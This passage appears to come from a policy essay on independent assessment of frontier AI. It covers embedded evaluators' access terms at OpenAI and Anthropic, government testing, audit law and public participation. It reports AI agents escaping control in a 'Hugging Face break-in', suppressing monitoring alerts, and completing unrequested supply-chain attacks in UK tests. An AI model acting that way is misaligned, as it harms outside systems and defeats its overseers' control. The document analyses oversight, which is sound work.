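Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would also give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it justifies removing the same material as the first, so outsiders can't tell which passages Anthropic removed for safety and which for profit. Another assessor bound by the same confidentiality terms could at least check whether METR had interpreted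 the evidence fairly.

### From the September pledges to the November terms

While METR was at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". Anthropic chose Accenture as its first evaluator under its pledge, and McCandlish described METR's work as separate from that pledge.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The table compares METR's stay at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements that have the most detailed published terms. A dash marks a term missing from the accounts named in this section.

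| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 11 weeks | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Data on training and computing power, and results for unreleased models | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions, monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
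| Payment | None | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Staff contact | Interviews | Approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Overall conclusions, without most of the key evidence | Two reports | One report, on released models only |
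| Escalation | — | — | OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for all four assessors. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not elicit this behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that it would be visible in their reasoning. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within the agreed access. A preliminary agreement also covers another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

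Goodfire's work is the least like an outside check. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Apollo's terms let it publish a claim made in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that a team has been ignoring alerts, only if Apollo establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and honest mistakes, and the right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate. But an employee outside the approved group can't discuss a concern in any depth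 without OpenAI learning of the conversation, which will discourage those with the most awkward concerns from speaking.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses a broader restriction. Transluce staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish any results about it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was also meant only for internal use. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so it would learn if Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, but the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

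### Measured against the promise of employee-like access

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Charnock and colleagues define that phrase fairly precisely as parity with the employees who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers. They would let a developer refuse a request only if it gives the assessor a specific reason.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published six days after the pledges, sets five conditions, and OpenAI's arrangements meet some of them better than others:

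- **Independence.** Assessors should keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce meets this condition on its published terms. Goodfire's role is harder to reconcile with it.
- **Several viewpoints.** OpenAI has engaged four organizations with different specialties, which is a clear strength.
- **Transparency.** The letter allows only time-limited redactions that protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Transluce's agreement also covers "other non-public information", a category that could include most of what it sees.
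- **Protection from retaliation.** Assessors should be safe from retaliatory lawsuits and confident of their funding after an unflattering report. Working unpaid removes the threat of a withheld fee, but OpenAI can still decline to invite an assessor back.
- **Access.** Assessors should see what highly privileged employees see and be able to speak candidly with relevant staff one on one. The approved lists fall well short of this.

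Several people at METR and Transluce signed the letter in a personal capacity, and their organizations then accepted less than it asks for. The organizations may reasonably have preferred limited access to none. Transluce also has an understanding with OpenAI that a more complete assessment with broader access will follow in early 2027.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's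 assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting "deep access" to the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims.

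Both sides can be right, because deep access to a few things and broad access are useful for different purposes. Apollo may learn more about scheming from the training records it has the right to inspect than it would from months of reading Slack. Broad access is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to cover in the agreement. The Hugging Face break-in was arguably such a problem, since OpenAI had missed or failed to act on the earlier signs. OpenAI's terms seem adequate for testing particular claims but not for discovering what else might be wrong. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily, but concluded that it had not met Altman's commitment.

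OpenAI increased the suspicion by dismissing three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI defended its programme to NPR, but NPR's story includes no explanation from the company for the dismissals, so it doesn't establish why they happened. With Korbak's dismissal, the assessors lost a contact who knew the earlier investigation and favoured giving auditors more access.

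Developers have reasons to limit access besides avoiding embarrassment. Assessors who move between companies could carry secrets to a rival, and a court could order them to hand over their notes. Their systems can also be breached. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues recommend company-owned devices, supervision and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. Because these measures limit what information leaves the company, they are a reason to let trusted assessors see more on site.

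### Reporting what an assessor could not check

Access to material provides evidence only once someone has examined the material and worked out what it shows. Suppose a developer gives an assessor a million agent transcripts, and the assessor reads 3,000 chosen at random and finds no misbehaviour. At 95 percent confidence, up to about 0.1 percent of the transcripts, or 1,000, could still contain misbehaviour. If the assessor uses AI agents to read the sample and they miss 40 percent of bad cases, the limit rises to about 1,700. If the developer chose the 3,000 transcripts, the assessor cannot infer any such limit for the rest.

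An assessor can show whether results differ between the evidence it collected and the evidence it was given by reporting on each separately. Suppose it tests a monitoring system on 200 cases and the monitor catches 180, or 90 percent. The monitor caught 145 of the 150 cases the developer supplied (97 percent) and 35 of the 50 the assessor wrote (70 percent). The developer's cases may have been too easy or the assessor's unusually hard, but readers who saw only the combined figure would not know that the rates differed.

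The new agreements allow some useful reporting of this kind. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess. METR's report on Anthropic describes the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures reveal very little confidential information, so it is hard to justify the summer agreement that kept OpenAI's redactions hidden.

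Even so, if assessors say only that redactions "affected our conclusions", readers don't know how much those conclusions depend on the hidden material. Assessors could give two conclusions, one based on everything they saw and one based only on what they can publish. METR did something close to this in May, when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion but said it would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone. Readers could compare the two conclusions to see how much they were taking on trust, and the developer could see which redactions most damaged its credibility.

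Charnock and colleagues also propose that assessors publish at least quarterly and say which of their recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would publish its own plan and progress. These reports would help with a gap left by the summer exercise at OpenAI, where the assessors had to repeat the company's claim that it had fixed the problems they found. Having assessors return to test the fixes would settle the matter better than a written assurance.

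## Government testing and legally required audits

METR and Redwood Research had inside access to AI companies in 2026 only because the companies allowed it. A government can make such access mandatory. It can take on four roles: testing a model itself, requiring the developer to have it assessed, licensing the assessors, and deciding whether the developer may release it. A country can adopt any of these roles without the others, and in early December 2026 several existed only as proposals.

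| Role | In force | Proposed in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | British and American institutes test by agreement; the European Commission has legal power to evaluate models | Compulsory review by the National Security Agency |
| Requiring an assessment | External evaluators for companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice; a yearly compliance audit in Illinois | A yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |
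| Licensing assessors | No federal scheme in the US | Federal licences for private verifiers |
| Deciding on release | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model; neither the US nor the UK requires approval before release | Emergency suspension, or approval before release |

### What the government institutes test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release under agreements with developers. AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department. The US Commerce Secretary created CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and a draft bill of June 2026 would have given it a basis in law. Without that basis, a later secretary could reshape or close it.

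President Trump issued an executive order on 2 June 2026 that, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, told US agencies to develop a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order also states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or clearance, so an alarming finding can delay a release only if the developer chooses to wait. The UK also has no statute that would let AISI demand access to a model or block its release.

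Developers can change a model in response to a test finding even when the finding can't block the model's release. OpenAI wrote in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that the two institutes' work on capabilities and biological-misuse safeguards had led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. It gave no examples there, and it has an interest in presenting voluntary testing as sufficient. But the claim is plausible, because a tester who gets around a safeguard shows the developer a specific flaw, and fixing it usually costs less than delaying the release.

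AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, reported by The Next Web in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), show what a government tester can add. In a full simulation, a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked Astra to do this, and the targets were outside its task.

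OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers, were switched off for the test. The rates therefore describe the underlying model, while customers would have used a more restricted version. The rates still matter if someone steals the model, or if the developer's own staff run it with weaker safeguards, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

AISI's figures also rank the two models in the opposite order from OpenAI's. In the trap that OpenAI built from the July incident, Sol often attacked the surrounding systems and Astra never did, so anyone who read only OpenAI's results would have thought Astra was better behaved. Both results can be right, because OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks in a different setting, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. In a hypothetical case where two models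 each start an attack in 30 percent of runs, and one completes a fifth of its attacks while the other completes nine tenths, their rates of completed attacks will be 6 and 27 percent. Attempts are a better measure of whether a model stays within its task, while completed attacks better measure the damage when it doesn't.

AISI's results came out on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout of Astra began. OpenAI may have known the results before the launch, since AISI had tested a pre-release version, but the businesses deciding whether to give Astra access to their systems could not have known them then.

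### What developers must arrange for themselves

In the second role, a government requires the developer to arrange testing by others. The European Union does this through the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. An appendix to the Code, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

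Under the Code, a signatory doesn't need outside evaluators in two main cases: if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organizations can do the work. A signatory that relies on this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they put it on the market. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, but the Commission can act against a model later.

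Illinois has gone further on audits than any other American state. Charnock and colleagues quote two provisions of its Senate Bill 315, passed in 2026. One requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law. The other requires it to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The developer only has to describe this approach, so it could apparently comply by writing that it seldom uses third parties for these assessments.

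California's Senate Bill 53 does not require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

At the federal level there is only a voluntary accord, which no court can enforce. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four outside assessors in November, as ITPro reported. But OpenAI's chief executive had already promised access for outside assessors two weeks before the accord, so it's hard to say how much the accord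 added.

### Compliance is a different question from risk

An Illinois-style audit establishes whether a developer did what it was supposed to do, not how dangerous its model is. A developer can meet all its obligations and still have a dangerous model.

Suppose a developer's framework requires a trial with 40 novices before release and a signature from the head of safety. The developer runs the trial, finds no significant difference, and gets the signature. An auditor can confirm this and report full compliance, even though a trial that small would probably miss a doubling of the novices' success rate. Another developer runs a trial with 400 novices that gives good evidence of low risk, but publishes its report three weeks after its own deadline. The auditor has to report a violation, although this developer knows far more about its model than the first does.

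If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, the developer can make the audit easier by promising less. For example, replacing "will" with "may" in the framework removes a possible violation without changing the model. Lawmakers can prevent some of this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks.

Compliance audits are still useful because a company's procedures are easier to verify than the probability of an epidemic. A risk characterization that relies on a safeguard is invalid if the company failed to turn that safeguard on. Auditors can also learn about the risk itself, for example by finding that staff ignored alerts. However, a clean audit does not show that a model is safe.

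Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to do both jobs. The auditors would verify what a company claims, and also evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. To show readers how far to trust a conclusion, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. The proposal recommends this as the baseline for frontier AI.
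- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with fewer assumptions taken on trust.
- **AAL-4** is high enough for the auditor to rule out deception by the company on any matter that would change the conclusions.

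Nobody can yet conduct audits at the top two levels, for technical and organizational reasons, so the proposal recommends research and pilots. Even the best audit now available can't rule out that a determined company has fooled its auditor.

The levels measure confidence in the audit's findings, not the safety of the model. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a model is dangerous, or that a company followed a weak framework. A buyer who sees "AAL-2" on a report therefore also needs to know what question the audit was meant to answer.

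Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Yearly audits alone are too slow for this. An audit completed in August 2026 would have ended just before September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would distinguish in federal law between auditing compliance and assessing risk. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. A "very large" developer, with more than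 $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This would give verifiers a standard that no existing safety framework provides, but it is a lenient one. If a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. A $100 million safeguard that cut the chance to 0.1 percent would reduce expected harm by $9 billion, yet the developer would pass without adding it.

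The standard also allows more danger from more useful models, whereas limits in aviation and nuclear power don't rise with the value of the flight or the electricity. A verifier would have to estimate benefits as well as harms, so it would need economists as much as people who test models.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. A verifier could lose its licence if it was no longer independent or its methods became obsolete. It could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make.

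That exception would push verifiers towards reporting every weakness they find. The polluting plants' auditors in Gujarat gained by being lenient, whereas a lenient verifier under this bill could lose its business. A verifier might also protect itself by mixing the serious weaknesses into a list of a hundred minor ones. The threat of losing business is weaker for rare catastrophes, since a badly protected model may cause no visible harm for years. The developer would also still choose its verifier, a problem the bill's sponsors seem aware of. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

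Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of licensed verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a testing rule. That is probably true, but competition for clients could equally reward verifiers that demand the least of developers, so the argument depends on the government actually withdrawing licences from lax verifiers.

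The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

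Much of the dispute is about state law. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The outline she released on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, though she had not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress sits in January must be reintroduced, so whatever passes may look quite different from the July text.

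### Who could stop a release

The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

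The power to stop internal use looks like a real advance after the Hugging Face break-in, but it applies only when a catastrophic risk is "present or impending". The bill defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The warning signs OpenAI missed in May and June probably would not have met that test. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum analysis of the bill, concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom supports the bill but also wants officials to be able to press a company to fix a gap in its safeguards before a catastrophe is near.

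A second bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluate the model before every covered release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

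The review would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. That fits the agency's expertise but leaves out other important concerns, such as how the model behaves. Such a review could have cleared GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because of its behavior.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further. Her proposed National AI Charter Act would require high-risk systems to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and to receive federal approval before release. Any AI business valued at $1 billion or more would need permission from Congress to do business. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework, not an introduced bill, and that it doesn't define an "AI company".

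### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can also impose safety measures under laws that long predate AI. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous.

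The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, arguing that the potential harm to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A judge who reached that question would have to weigh much the same things as a risk characterization does, with sworn evidence and lawyers on both sides.

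Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. The civil penalties look minor compared with such an order. The state asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. If each incident counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost each defendant $200,000, though the court could count violations differently.

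OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit appears to single out one company for a challenge every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK described the complaint in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

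A lawsuit usually comes too late to characterize a risk, since the harm has already happened. Bonta's suit could still affect later OpenAI models before their release, because it is about how the company trains and tests them. But it could also lead companies to publish less about risks, since the complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Bonta's office had another way to get information, having served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, whereas an embedded assessor whose request OpenAI refuses can only report the refusal.

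### Whether the state should be the assessor

The strongest argument for assessment by the state is its power to compel answers. Another is its access to classified information. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace a government review. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, a tester may need to know which steps are hardest. Governments classify much of that knowledge, but officials with clearances can check the model's answers against it.

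A government also doesn't sell the model, so AISI had no product launch to protect when it published an unflattering result about Astra. But governments do have money at stake. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites budget projections that the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, which suggests that financial interests don't always decide what a government does, though one lawsuit isn't enough to tell how often they do.

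The most practical objection is that governments may lack the capacity to review models. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, staff and agility. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government missed the review deadline, so a staff shortage could allow a release without a completed review. Suppose developers submit 30 models and major updates a year, and a team needs 30 days to review each. One team can review about 12 a year, so an agency with two teams would miss six. It would miss many more if half the reviews needed the full 60 days. Without the deadline, however, an understaffed agency could delay a useful model indefinitely.

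Political pressure is harder to measure. The Commerce Department houses CAISI and regulates exports of AI chips, and under the FRONTIER Act it would also license verifiers and issue emergency orders. Lau and colleagues summarize a *New York Times* account of a Commerce investigation into a major Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling. According to that account, agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even if it did, the department answers to the president and deals daily with the largest AI companies, which exposes it to the kind of pressure that independent assessment is supposed to remove.

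National rivalry can have a similar effect. Officials who believe their country is in a race may hesitate to hold back a domestic model, for the same reason that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. The NSA would have a further conflict, because an intelligence agency can use the flaws a model finds. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so its verifiers would not have to consider what the government might do with a model. Foreign buyers might discount an American agency's verdict on an American model, and American buyers might discount a Chinese agency's verdict. OpenAI has proposed a network of national institutes that share methods and recognize one another's evidence. That could work between allies, but it would be harder to arrange between governments that don't trust each other.

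These objections apply less to a government that guarantees access for outside assessors and repeats only the few tests on which a release depends than to one that does all the testing. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment welcomed federally required third-party evaluation as a fast way to build capacity outside the executive branch. A small public body could handle conflicts like the one between AISI's and OpenAI's rankings of Astra and Sol, but it would need the power to make a developer wait, perhaps for two or three weeks, while both sets of testers explained the difference.

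## What the public can add, and the evidence that it does

When a public body makes a developer wait to release a model, it acts on behalf of people who mostly don't know about the review. Some of them know things the testers don't, and many would disagree with the testers about which harms matter most. The 1996 committee wanted these people involved while assessors were still trying to understand the risk, but governments and companies usually consult them later, if at all.

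### Affected by a model that could reach anyone

The National Academies suggested that an organization identify the interested and affected parties by asking who has useful information, who has taken part in similar decisions, and who has wanted to. It should also ask who may be affected, who may be affected without knowing it, and who would reasonably be angry at being left out. For a landfill, these parties are a few neighbourhoods and some haulage companies. A frontier model may affect almost everyone, so asking who is affected doesn't help a developer decide whom to invite.

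For AI, an affected party is anyone who may be harmed or helped by a decision about a model, even if they never use it. The decision may be to release the model, delay it, or run it only inside the company. Grouping people by how the effects reach them makes the definition easier to apply.

| How the effects arrive | Examples | Who could speak for them |
|---|---|---|
| They use the model | People who rely on it for health or legal advice | Users, chosen by lot |
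| Someone uses it against them | Victims of fraud or cyberattacks | Consumer and victims' groups |
| They deal with the consequences | Hospital staff, fraud investigators | The people who do the work, in person |
| It reaches their systems during a test | Companies connected to the internet | Their security staff |
| They lose if release is delayed | Patients waiting for research that the model could speed up | Patient groups |
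| They can't take part | Young children, future generations | Appointed advocates |

In July 2026, OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face before Hugging Face knew that OpenAI was running it. A developer that had considered only its customers would not have thought of Hugging Face as an affected party.

Some groups need to take part in person. The Academies thought that officials planning a pesticide study should almost certainly consult farm workers, who know best how people actually apply the pesticide. For other purposes, surrogates are enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board analyses air crashes mainly with experts from the organizations involved, without formal public input, and its findings are widely accepted. The Academies warned that one or two embarrassing decisions could quickly end that acceptance.

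AI developers start with less trust. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Ten percent had high trust in technology companies to develop AI responsibly, and 50 percent had little or none. By comparison, 57 percent had high trust in universities. Some of this distrust would probably extend to surrogates picked by a developer, so it might be better for a university or public body to pick them.

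Choosing people by lot represents the general public fairly well but can miss small groups with a lot at stake. Suppose one person in 200 works in a job that a model would seriously disrupt. The chance that a random panel of 40 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 percent. With 500 people it is about 92 percent, but two or three people among 500 may get little attention. A developer that needs those workers' knowledge should invite them directly, and use the lottery to find out what people in general consider acceptable.

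Neither method solves the problem that models are used across borders while most panels are confined to one country. A report by the research group Connected by Data, summarized by The Living Library, offers five templates for citizens' assemblies on AI, including one in which citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports. Such a review seems more feasible than assembling a global panel for each model.

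### Deliberation, consultation, polling and lobbying

Suppose a developer is building a model that can operate a customer's computer. It could ask for other people's views in several ways:

- Before designing its tests, it brings together its testers, bank fraud staff and people who can't use a keyboard, to discuss what might go wrong and what the model would be good for. This is deliberation.
- After deciding on a release plan, it publishes the plan and accepts comments for 30 days. This is consultation.
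- It asks 1,000 people whether they would let an AI model use their computer. This is polling.
- A banking association privately asks its executives to block the model from banking websites. This is lobbying.

The fraud staff might say the same thing in the meeting as in a written comment, but only the meeting comes early enough to change the tests. The National Research Council also distinguished deliberation from ordinary public participation because experts take part throughout and everyone contributes on equal terms, instead of citizens making statements to a panel of officials. Public comment periods are open to anyone, but a later National Academies study noted that they may or may not influence the decision.

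Lobbyists can influence a rule earlier than either. US agencies can choose whom they listen to, and interest groups often have great influence before the public knows a rule is being considered, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Public Participation in Rulemaking at Federal Agencies* (2020). The banking association's request might be a good one, but the people who can't use a keyboard would have no chance to respond to it.

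An ordinary poll measures what people think before they have heard much about the subject. In a deliberative poll, organizers interview a random sample, give the participants balanced briefings, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then interview them again. The difference between the two interviews gives some idea of what the public would think if it had the time.

### Three reasons to involve people

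The National Academies gave normative, substantive and instrumental reasons for participation. They have quite different force for a frontier release.

The normative reason for involving the public is that people in a democracy should have a say in decisions that may harm them. This applies strongly to AI, since many of the people at risk are not customers and can't opt out. Voters have a say through their governments only if those governments have the power to decide, and neither the US nor the UK requires approval before a release. The principle also doesn't settle how much say each person should have, and a panel of 500 can't consent on behalf of several billion people.

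The substantive reason for public participation is that participants can improve the assessment with knowledge the assessors lack. This is most plausible for matters outside the laboratory, such as how long a small clinic takes to install a security update, or whether a bank clerk would recognize a cloned voice. Most people can't help determine whether a model recognized that it was being tested. Affected parties can therefore contribute more to estimates of how likely and severe a harm would be than to measurements of what a model can do.

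The instrumental reason for involving the public is that people accept decisions more readily when they consider the process fair. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operator wanted to vent radioactive krypton gas, but the neighbours did not believe official assurances that the risk was minor. The governor consulted two environmental organizations that represented the opposition's views. Once the organizations were satisfied that the risk was acceptable, he approved the venting.

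An AI developer needs this kind of acceptance less, because it can release a model without its neighbours' permission. Acceptance is also a poor sign that a decision is safe. The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation* describes an experiment in which Joseph Arvai gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator on a space mission. He told some of them that experts had planned the mission, and others that the plans had drawn equally on experts and active public participation. The second group supported the decision significantly more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. Hearing that the public had taken part was enough to raise support, so a developer could gain support by convening a public panel even if it ignored the panel's advice.

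### The 2008 review

The best general evidence comes from *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), a National Research Council review edited by Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern. It concluded that participation, when done well, improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions and makes everyone involved better able to take part in policy. Doing it well required a clear purpose, a commitment to use the results, enough money and staff, and suitable timing. Agencies also had to consider how they would carry out the decision and be willing to learn from experience.

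The largest study behind this conclusion, by Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, covered 239 cases. They rated over 90 percent of the negotiations and mediations as highly successful, compared with fewer than a quarter of the processes based on public meetings and hearings. But they noted that intensive processes sometimes reached agreement by leaving people out or ignoring issues, which makes a process look better to its participants than it is.

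The EPA has negotiated some rules with the interested parties, as it did with drinking water, and written others in the conventional way. Laura Langbein compared eight negotiated rules with six conventional ones. The 152 participants she questioned rated the negotiated rules higher on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the science, but opponents challenged those rules in court just as often as the conventional ones. A comparison of 20 estuaries in a participatory federal programme with 10 outside it showed a similar pattern. People in the programme reported more trust and fairness but did worse on a measure of how much they cooperated.

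Participants' opinions of a process therefore seem to improve more reliably than their later behaviour. Much of the evidence on quality consists of such opinions, and someone who enjoyed the meetings may also rate the science highly. The National Academies acknowledged this problem and that researchers who favour participation may be more likely to study it.

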